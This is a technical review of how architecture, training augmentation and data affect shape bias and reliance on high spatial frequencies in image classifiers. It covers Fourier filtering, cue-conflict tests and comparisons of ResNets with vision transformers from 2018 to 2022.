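# How architecture, pretraining scale and data change high-frequency reliance in vision models

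## Spatial frequency, shape bias and how reliance is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "oven". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from example photographs to tell categories apart, and they can use features that people don't notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed the coarse content from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, then trained and tested networks on the fine detail that remained. This detail was too faint for people to see without amplification, but the networks still named the right category about half the time.

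Models have since grown larger and changed in design. They are trained on far more images, and many now learn from captions instead of category labels. Researchers disagree about whether larger or differently designed models stop using detail that people cannot see or use other such detail instead. They disagree partly because they have measured different things under similar names. Some measure whether a network classifies objects more by shape than by texture. Others measure which scales of detail it is sensitive to, or whether it uses patterns that people cannot see.

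### An image as a sum of waves

A 224 × 224 greyscale image, a common input size for vision models, is a table of 50,176 brightness values. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes that covers the whole image. It repeats *u* times across the width and *v* times down the height, and has a strength and a starting position.

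To find out how much of a given wave an image contains, one multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Where the image is light and dark in the same places as the wave, the products pile up; otherwise they mostly cancel. The result, *F*(*u*, *v*), is a complex number whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its starting position. Adding all the waves together again with these weights returns the original image exactly. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the formula for a rectangle of any size; for the 224-pixel square it comes to:

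$$\text{brightness}(x, y) = \frac{1}{224^2} \sum_{u,\,v} F(u, v)\, e^{2\pi i (ux + vy)/224}$$

*x* and *y* are a pixel's column and row, and *u* and *v* each run from −111 to 112, where a minus sign reverses the wave's direction. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine that repeat *u* times across the image and *v* times down it.

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness or colour varies across an image, counted in cycles per image. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a scene, and high frequencies carry its fine detail. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels has 28 cycles per image. The finest possible pattern along a row or column alternates light and dark pixels, so it repeats every 2 pixels and has 112 cycles per image. Diagonal waves, counted along their own direction, go up to about 158. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 14 and 112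 cycles per image are three octaves apart.

Cycles per image measure detail relative to the frame rather than physical size, so a dog's fur has a higher frequency when the dog takes up less of the frame. In CIFAR-10, another common dataset, images are 32 pixels wide, which limits the frequency along a row to 16 cycles per image. That would count as fairly coarse in a 224-pixel image. "High frequency" is therefore relative to image size, and papers use different cutoffs for it.

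### The spectrum of natural images

The power of a wave is the square of its strength. In ordinary photographs, power falls with frequency roughly as 1/*f*². Going from 14 to 56 cycles per image multiplies the frequency by four, so the power drops to about a sixteenth. (In papers, "1/*f* spectrum" usually refers to strength, not power.) *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the observation of this 1/*f*² pattern to work published in 1987 and repeats one explanation, that a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

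*Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a single photograph, while *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports an average closer to 2.4. With an exponent of 2.4, the 1/16 above would be about 1/28.

Each high-frequency wave therefore has little power, but there are many more of them. The number of distinct waves in an octave grows as the square of the frequency, which cancels the 1/*f*² decline in power per wave, so each octave holds about the same total power. Dividing the spectrum into octaves or similar bands thus makes more sense than using bands of equal width. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) uses twelve logarithmically spaced bands to keep enough signal in the upper ones.

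The curve also bends at the highest frequencies, and *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* attributes its shape there to camera calibration, optical blur and later processing rather than to the scene.

### Texture, fine detail and invisible patterns

It is tempting to treat texture, high frequency and imperceptibility as three words for one thing. Simple cases pull them apart.

Broad stripes, each 16 pixels wide, are a texture by any ordinary standard, yet their fundamental frequency is low, at 7 cycles per image. The outline of a knife is part of its shape, but a sharp outline contains high frequencies, because building an abrupt step from dark to light out of smooth waves requires every frequency up to the highest the image allows. Removing the high frequencies blurs the edge.

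High-frequency patterns can also be easy to see. One-pixel stripes in pure black and white have a frequency of 112 cycles per image, and anyone can see them from close up. People missed the detail in the experiment by Yin and colleagues because it was faint. A low-frequency pattern can be just as faint. For example, hardly anyone would notice a gradual shading that completes one cycle across the image and departs from the average brightness by a single grey level out of 255. A network could still learn to use this shading if every photograph of a boat in a dataset contained it.

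An imperceptible feature is a pattern that predicts the label but that people do not notice. It need not be high-frequency, though there is reason to expect that many are. A weak signal is easier to detect where the image has little power, and photographs have the least power per Fourier component at high frequencies. This is only a tendency, so a model that ignored high frequencies could still rely on imperceptible features at lower ones. Consistent with this, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that noise disrupts networks at frequencies both above and below those at which it disrupts people.

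Researchers define texture in different ways. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define it as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, without mentioning frequency. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, include high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail in their definition. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, define it broadly enough to include dog fur, small repeated units and surface noise. One of their test sets consists of large letters made up of small letters, where "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. A result about texture under one of these definitions may therefore tell us little about texture under another.

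### Architectures and training objectives

The convolutional network is one of two designs that recur in this report. It slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so units deep in the network depend on wide regions of the image. Studies of convolutional networks usually test ResNet-50, which has 50 layers.

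A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its self-attention layers then replace each vector with a weighted mix of all the vectors, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer on. The weights depend on what the patches contain. A 224-pixel image yields 256 patches of 14 pixels or 49 patches of 32. With 14-pixel patches, a wave of fewer than 16 cycles per image does not complete a cycle inside any one patch, so the network has to combine information from several patches to capture a full cycle.

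Either design can be trained in different ways. In supervised training, each image comes with a category label, and training adjusts the network to make that label more probable. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels or captions and takes its task from the images themselves. Hermann and colleagues tested several such methods, including one in which the network predicts which of four angles an image has been rotated by, and SimCLR, in which it learns to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. DINOv2, a widely used later model, combines filling in hidden patches with self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

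Contrastive language-image pretraining trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures, so that each picture's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP is the best-known example. SigLIP is similar but uses a different loss, the formula that measures the network's errors during training. The image network is called a vision encoder, and it turns a picture into a vector for use in other tasks.

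Models seldom differ in only one of these choices. A CLIP vision transformer differs from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in architecture, objective, and the number and variety of its training images. It usually also differs in augmentation, the random cropping, blurring and recolouring of images during training. These differences can make comparisons misleading. Hermann and colleagues found that SimCLR was less texture-biased than ordinary supervised training, but that a supervised network given the same augmentation was even less texture-biased.

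### Four kinds of test

High-frequency reliance is the degree to which a model's correct answers depend on the high-frequency content of the image. The most direct test removes a band of frequencies from the image and records the loss of accuracy. A low-pass filter sets every wave above some frequency to zero and transforms the result back into an image, while a high-pass filter removes the low frequencies. Blurring is a low-pass filter that weakens high frequencies gradually. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes other experiments that delete single frequencies or keep only one band.

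Filtering experiments test different things depending on whether the training images are filtered too. If experimenters filter only the test images, a drop in accuracy suggests that the trained network needed the missing band, but the network may instead fail because filtered images are unfamiliar. If they also filter the training images, as Yin and colleagues did, success shows that the remaining band contains enough information for classification, but not whether a network trained on ordinary photographs uses that information.

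Filtering also removes more than its target. Burgert and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, meant to suppress texture, cut high-frequency energy to 31% of the original but also lowered a measure of how well outlines survive to 58%. On a 224-pixel image, that blur halves the strength of waves at about 21 cycles per image and leaves under 1% at 56, while the broad stripes described above, at 7 cycles, keep about 93%. It therefore preserves coarse textures but damages sharp outlines. It also removes detail that people use. In tests by Subramanian and colleagues, human recognition typically suffered most from noise at around 28 to 56 cycles per image, so a network's failure on blurred images doesn't show that it relies on detail people can't see.

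The amount a filter removes matters even more when comparing two kinds of damage. In their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and suppressed local shape by cutting the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after the filtering and 28% after the shuffling. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape.

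Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the second treatment may destroy more of the information that identifies the object. To estimate this loss independently of the networks under test, they use fixed, hand-designed image features to compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, for clean and damaged images. Their index is 1 − *J*(damaged)/*J*(clean), which is zero when the categories remain as distinct as before. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to warping that disrupts shape, which suggests that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

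The objection is sound, but the reversal is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments, using Gaussian blur instead of the edge-preserving filter and smooth warping instead of shuffled pieces. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, the five networks already kept 68% of their accuracy on average under blur and 72% under warping. The index is also based on up to 512 components fitted to the same 800 clean images that supply the baseline, so it may partly measure how much an image differs from its original, whether or not its category has become harder to recognize. Neither study establishes how much convolutional networks rely on texture, and neither isolates reliance on high frequencies, since blur also removes outlines.

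A second kind of test keeps the image's content and adds noise in one band. It measures frequency sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when that band is disturbed. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time. Subramanian and colleagues used noise one octave wide and, because people can take the same test, compared 76 networks with 14 human observers. They call the band in which noise impairs recognition a channel, and describe it by its centre, width and peak sensitivity.

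A network can be sensitive to noise in a frequency band without relying on that band, because noise adds a new pattern to the image and the network's filters may respond to it. Subramanian and colleagues note that noise masking and filtering give different results in people. Sensitivity also depends on the strength of the noise. Relative to the image's power at the same frequency, a single added wave of fixed strength is sixteen times as large at 56 cycles as at 14, so some extra sensitivity at high frequencies is to be expected. Octave-wide noise largely avoids this problem because each octave of a photograph holds similar power.

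A third kind of test uses cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a model assigns *n*ₛ such images to the shape class and *n*ₜ to the texture class, its shape bias is *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ). The claim that convolutional networks favour texture is based on this test. It measures which cue a model follows more often when the two conflict, not how much the model needs either one in ordinary photographs.

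Shape bias ignores images that a model assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class. Hermann and colleagues report a ResNet-50 that chose the shape class for 11.7% of images and the texture class for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5% and leaves out the remaining 40% or so. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a model has become worse at texture but no better at shape, an ambiguity that *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also raises. Shape bias does not by itself measure frequency reliance, because the texture may be coarse or fine.

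The last test uses linear probes, which are linear models fitted on a network's frozen features to find out what can be read from them. Kitessa and Zhao fit such probes to predict what share of an image's power lies in each of their twelve bands. A successful probe does not prove that the fine detail has survived in the features. Meadows have more fine structure than skies, so features that only distinguished the two would help the prediction.

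Information that a network encodes may play little part in its decisions. Hermann and colleagues decoded the shape class of cue-conflict images from the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for texture. But when AlexNet's own classification matched either the shape or the texture class, it matched shape only 37.5% of the time.

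## 2018 to 2020: convolutional networks found to use texture and high frequencies

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often rely on texture to recognise objects. The common view in 2018 was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Researchers also found that these networks can classify images by detail people barely see, and that changing the training could alter their reliance on texture and such detail even when the architecture stayed the same.

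### The cue-conflict test

The main evidence that convolutional networks use texture came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 photographs of textures. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, and the textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in their main test classified correctly.

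They then combined the two sets by style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The score leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Among their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The same measure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

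The human score is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures. By Hermann and colleagues' count, these participants got only 14.2% right, when guessing would give 6.25%. Perhaps people can't ignore shape, or perhaps the participants couldn't recognise many of the textures. The style-transfer algorithm relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network, so it may preserve what such networks need to identify a texture better than what people need. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) adds that the icons themselves depicted shapes, which could have nudged people towards shape answers.

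The networks' scores also depend on how much of the image is covered in texture. Style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object, so Tartaglini and colleagues gradually faded the background to white. They showed each network an image along with one match in shape and one in texture, and recorded which match had the internal vector more similar to the image's. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 favoured shape in 2% of trials with the full textured background and in slightly more than half with a white one. They found a similar pattern with the original scoring method. Some of the shape preference in their own test came from overlapping pixels, since even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favoured shape when the matching outlines were in the same place. But the trained networks still favoured shape when the outlines were in random positions. The 22.1% therefore describes how ResNet-50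 handles images covered in texture from edge to edge. In 2025, critics questioned whether cue conflict measures reliance at all.

### Training on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether ResNet-50 could learn to use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. The network's shape bias rose to 81%.

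To check that the repainting had removed useful texture, they trained versions of ResNet-50 that classify an image from small patches, regardless of how the patches fit together. With patches 9 pixels wide, the right category was among the network's top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of the stylized ones. A network can thus do well on ordinary ImageNet by using local patterns, but the convolutional design does not force it to.

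The network trained on stylized images made fewer errors than the standard one on most kinds of damaged images, but more on blurred images. On a standard measure of error under image damage, where lower is better, it scored 71.2 for Gaussian noise, compared with 79.8 for the standard network, and 88.8 for defocus blur, compared with 74.7. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings added high-frequency content and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. If so, a large rise in shape bias came with more reliance on high frequencies.

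### Low frequencies first

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured frequency directly. They split each 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency part, with waves up to a cutoff of *r* cycles per image, and a high-frequency part with the rest. With *r* = 12, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original to a person, and the high-frequency part is barely recognizable.

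Wang and colleagues present eight test images that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part alone, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. In these cases the network relied on the high-frequency part, which people can hardly see. They picked the images as illustrations, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

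They also tracked when the network learned low and high frequencies. After one pass through the training data, it could classify about 40% of the training images from waves of up to 4 cycles alone, and it learned higher frequencies later. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, training took 300 passes instead of 100 and the network learned almost nothing from those waves. Their explanation is that coarse content is more consistently related to the category across images, so using it reduces the error fastest at the start.

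Networks trained only on the low-frequency part of images reached between 62% and 77% accuracy on unfiltered images, depending on the cutoff. Networks trained only on the high-frequency part reached between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%.

This comparison favours low frequencies, however, because a network trained on the high part is tested on images with strong coarse content it has never seen, while for a network trained on the low part the test images add only some faint detail. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the test images as well. Their networks reached over 30% accuracy on ImageNet from images that looked like blobs of colour, and their success with fine detail, described earlier, shows that fine detail also carries information that generalises to new images. Yin and colleagues suspected a link between such detail and adversarial examples, which are small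 deliberate changes that make a network misclassify an image. According to other work from 2019, these changes can contain features that predict the label.

Researchers also say that networks learn "low frequencies first" when they mean the frequency of the function a network computes, which is how quickly its output changes as its input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes this from the frequency of the image, which is what the finding by Wang and colleagues concerns. A network could respond abruptly to a change in a coarse pattern, which would be a high frequency in the function but a low one in the image.

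### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues mapped which frequencies disturb a trained network. They took a single wave *U*, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1, and added it to a test image *X*:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + s\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *i* and *j* give the wave's position in the spectrum, *v* sets its strength, and *s* is +1 or −1 at random. They repeated this for many images and recorded the error rate for each wave. Plotting the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre, gives a Fourier heat map.

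On ImageNet, *v* was 15.7, which typically changes each pixel of a 224-pixel image by about 7% of the full brightness range. People can see these waves and still recognise the object, but some of them reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to below 30%. A network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to the training images made a network far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to make it fail, had the same two effects. On images with noise only in the lowest frequencies, a normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

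The same trade-off appeared with more realistic damage. Shot noise (the grain in a photograph taken in poor light) and pixelation mostly disturb high frequencies relative to the spectrum of a natural image, while fog and reduced contrast mostly disturb low ones. The table gives the same architecture's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each kind of training, with accuracy on damaged images averaged over five levels of severity.

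| Training | Undamaged | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 68 | 73 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 85 | 73 | 77 |
| Low-pass filter on the input | 92 | 74 | 92 | 82 | 69 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 71 | 95 | 95 |

This is the first evidence that reliance on high frequencies can shift to other frequencies. A heat map alone measures only sensitivity, but the low-pass network strengthens the evidence because its filter removes high frequencies, so it has to rely on lower ones. Like the networks trained with noise or adversarial images, it does better on shot noise and pixelation and worse on fog and contrast. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a different test. Their adversarially trained network hardly responded to content above 12 cycles per image, but it responded to content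 above 4 cycles that the ordinary network ignored.

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always make a network robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, where most of an image's power lies. Fog also differs from noise in how its waves line up, which is not part of an average spectrum.

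The trade-off is not inevitable. AutoAugment applies a varied mix of image transformations, which an algorithm selected for accuracy on undamaged images. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness changes to keep the test fair, and the network trained with it was still more robust than an ordinarily trained one to fog, contrast changes and shot noise, though not to pixelation. Its heat map also showed that it was less robust than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

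### Augmentation and architecture

Hermann and colleagues asked how much of the texture bias comes from the convolutional design. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to identify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. The cleanest comparison used large letters (the shape) made up of small ones (the texture), because both are equally possible to identify. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter.

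Since the networks could learn shape, "The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" examines ImageNet training as a possible cause of their texture bias. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping only 8% of it, which can remove most of an object's outline but leave its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

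Appearance changes had a larger effect when combined. With random crops, adding colour distortion, blur and Gaussian noise raised shape bias to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph brought it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training brought it to 62.2%. The network became better at classifying by shape as well as worse at classifying by texture. It chose the shape category for 38.3% of all images, up from 11.7%, and the texture category for 23.3%, down from 48.4%. Its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

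Architecture made less difference. Four convolutional networks trained with random crops scored between 11.2% (VGG-16) and 28.2% (AlexNet). Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with self-attention in place of every convolution, which scored 20.2% against the original's 23.2%. Scores also varied between versions of the same architecture. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original cue-conflict study, but 25.3% when Geirhos and colleagues later tested a version from another software library, trained with random crops.

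The evidence that augmentation affects shape bias more than architecture does is good, but only for the range of architectures tested. The experiments combined several augmentations to raise shape bias as far as possible, while nearly all the architectures were convolutional. In the self-attention network, each position could draw only on a neighbourhood 7 positions wide, so the results are weak evidence about vision transformers, which have no such limit.

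It is also unclear whether augmentation changed shape bias and frequency reliance through the same mechanism. Of the single augmentations that Hermann and colleagues added to random crops, Gaussian noise raised shape bias the most, and it also made Yin and colleagues' networks less sensitive to high frequencies. But neither group measured both shape bias and frequency reliance in the same networks, and the stylized training had raised shape bias while making blur more harmful.

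The four studies from 2018 and 2019 also covered a limited range of training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet about 1.3 million, all with category labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested one network trained on Open Images, another labelled collection, and found a similar texture bias, but none of the four studies tested a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* calculates a network's sensitivity to different frequencies from its gradient, which describes how its output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. It reports that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its architecture as well as on the dataset and the training method.

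## 2021 to 2023: vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

By 2020, researchers had found that architecture made little difference to shape bias, but nearly all the networks they had compared were convolutional. Vision transformers allowed a stronger test because their self-attention spans the whole image. In the first comparisons, in 2021, transformers were more shape-biased and much more robust to missing parts of an image. But the transformers were often larger or trained with heavier augmentation. When later experiments matched the training, some of the difference remained, although convolutional networks could close the gap without self-attention.

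### Shape bias and patterns of error

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with a ResNet-50. All five were trained on the same labelled photographs, from ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21K. The transformers had a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images, but even the smaller ones had about 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 25 million for a ResNet-50.

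Tuli and colleagues also asked whether the networks fail on the same images as people. Two accurate classifiers agree on many images by chance, so they used Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies. If both classifiers are 80% accurate, they should agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. By this measure the transformers' errors were more like people's than the ResNet's were.

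This may largely repeat the shape-bias result. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, reports that κ between convolutional networks and people on cue-conflict images was 0.066 for a network with a shape bias of 20.5% and 0.195 for one with a shape bias of 81.4%. People mostly answer by shape, so a network that does the same will tend to get the same images right.

κ also ignores which wrong answer a classifier gives. With 16 categories there are 240 ways to mistake one for another, and when Tuli and colleagues compared how errors were spread over all 240, the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were. They then trained the ResNet and one transformer further on images with blur, noise, colour distortion and other changes. Shape bias rose in both, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee more human-like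 errors.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, compared networks of similar size. Their main transformer, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters and comes from a family designed to be trained on ImageNet alone. DeiT-S had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. But DeiT's usual training includes heavy augmentation, which their ResNet-50 had not received.

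The training images had a large effect on shape bias, as they did in convolutional networks. A DeiT-S trained on stylized ImageNet reached a shape bias of 93%, close to the human score of 95.9%, but it classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Naseer and colleagues also built a DeiT-S with two outputs, one trained to classify images and the other to imitate a shape-biased ResNet-50. The classification output had a shape bias of 39% and the imitation output 47%, so the score depends partly on how the network's features are read out.

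More recent work supports the view that transformers encode shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test whether recent models' features distinguish objects from their backgrounds. In several models, randomizing the textures did not affect the probes' performance, though this does not show that the models classify by shape.

### Missing and shuffled patches

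In 2021, Naseer and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out a random half of them. DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50.

Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy. Half a photograph usually contains enough information to do better, so the black squares probably disrupted the ResNet. A convolutional filter responds to their sharp borders as it slides over them. The squares also lined up with DeiT's patches, so each patch was either intact or entirely black, with no artificial edge inside it.

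Naseer and colleagues tested whether this alignment explained the result. When they shifted the grid, or blacked out single pixels instead of squares, the transformers generally kept their advantage, though the largest one lost much of its accuracy under the shifted grid. With much larger squares, the gap between the architectures shrank considerably. The alignment seems to explain only part of the difference.

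Training may explain more of the difference between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50. DeiT's usual recipe includes random erasing, which hides part of an image, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image over another. DeiT-S was therefore trained on incomplete objects, unlike the ResNet-50.

The transformers also kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks when Naseer and colleagues cut images into squares and shuffled them. This is surprising if shape bias means relying on an object's whole outline, since shuffling breaks up the outline. The transformers favoured shape when it conflicted with texture, but they could often classify ordinary photographs without the overall arrangement. Transformers trained on stylized images, however, lost about as much accuracy from shuffling as a ResNet-50 with the same training.

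### Matched training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the transformers were more than three times the size of ResNet-50 and the models differed in training data, augmentation and length of training. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 epochs each on ImageNet, and the models reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy. They then tested whether giving the ResNet parts of the transformer's recipe would remove the remaining differences.

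In one test, an attacker covers up to 10% of the image with textured patches chosen to cause errors. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%. Training accounted for all of this gap. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, raised it further to 52.4%.

The result was similar for small adversarial changes spread over the whole image. After adversarial training, DeiT-S correctly classified 40.32% of attacked images and ResNet-50 32.26%. The difference came from a minor design choice, the activation function. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU, which has a sharp corner, with the smooth GELU that transformers use raised its accuracy to 40.27%.

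But the transformer kept its lead on images unlike the training photographs. Its accuracy was 4.7 points higher on stylized ImageNet and 9.0 points higher on a set of difficult natural photographs, and its error score on damaged images was 9.9 points lower. Bai, Mei and colleagues concluded that the transformer architecture was mainly responsible and that other changes to training had only small effects.

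Two of the same researchers then challenged this conclusion in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They trained every network with the full DeiT recipe for 300 passes through the data. ResNet-50 still scored 6.3 points lower than DeiT-S on stylized images, so augmentation did not account for that gap. The recipe was designed for transformers and may have favoured DeiT-S, but the next experiments make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

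Wang, Bai and colleagues added transformer features to convolutional networks one at a time, without adding self-attention. The most effective was the transformer's first layer, which in DeiT-S cuts the image into separate 16-pixel patches. ResNet-50 instead starts with overlapping filters and shrinks the image fourfold in each direction. The table shows the results of giving a modified ResNet a patch-based first layer. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for damaged images.

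| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized | Sketches | Damaged (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 27.7 | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 29.1 | 42.8 |
| Modified ResNet | 80.0 | 10.8 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| with 4-pixel patches | 80.2 | 11.2 | 29.8 | 48.8 |
| with 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 14.8 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| with 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 17.2 | 32.4 | 42.5 |

The 16-pixel patches were enough to close the gap with DeiT-S on all three unusual kinds of image, but they lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about 2 points. Three other versions of the modified ResNet also gained between 4.1 and 6.4 points on stylized images.

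Wang, Bai and colleagues also tested filters 5 to 13 positions wide in place of the usual 3. They limited the added computation by using depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes a single feature map instead of all of them. Wider filters generally improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness, with smaller gains at the largest sizes.

Third, they removed some of the activation and normalization layers, as ConvNeXt had done. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrowed many parts of the transformer design and matched transformers' accuracy on a range of tasks. The effect of removing activation layers depended heavily on which ones remained. In one network, keeping only the first of three in each block cut ImageNet accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%, while keeping only the second raised it slightly.

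With all three changes, the best convolutional network scored 18.6% on stylized images, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S, and was slightly better on damaged ones. Architecture therefore affects how well a network classifies images with altered texture, but the network's first layer and the width of its filters can matter more than whether it uses attention.

Size also matters among transformers. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on stylized images rose from 9.5% for a tiny ViT with 5.7 million parameters to 21.8% for ViT-B, the base model, with 86.6 million. The tiny ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 in the same table, although the two models' training recipes were not identical.

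None of these benchmarks isolates frequency. Accuracy on stylized images also differs from shape bias, because the painted textures do not belong to any competing category. A network can score poorly because it can't recognize the shape, even if it doesn't prefer texture.

### Accuracy on filtered images

Bai, Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 with the same augmentations, then filtered the test images by frequency. ViT-B did better than both ResNets when only low frequencies remained, and worse than both when only high frequencies remained.

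ViT-B was much larger than ResNet-50, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain its weakness at high frequencies. ViT-B was the most accurate of the three models on unfiltered photographs, at 82.0% compared with 79.8% and 81.6%, so a general advantage from size should have helped it on both kinds of filtered image. Bai, Yuan and colleagues suggest that stacked self-attention layers act like a repeated low-pass filter, an idea that has also been studied theoretically.

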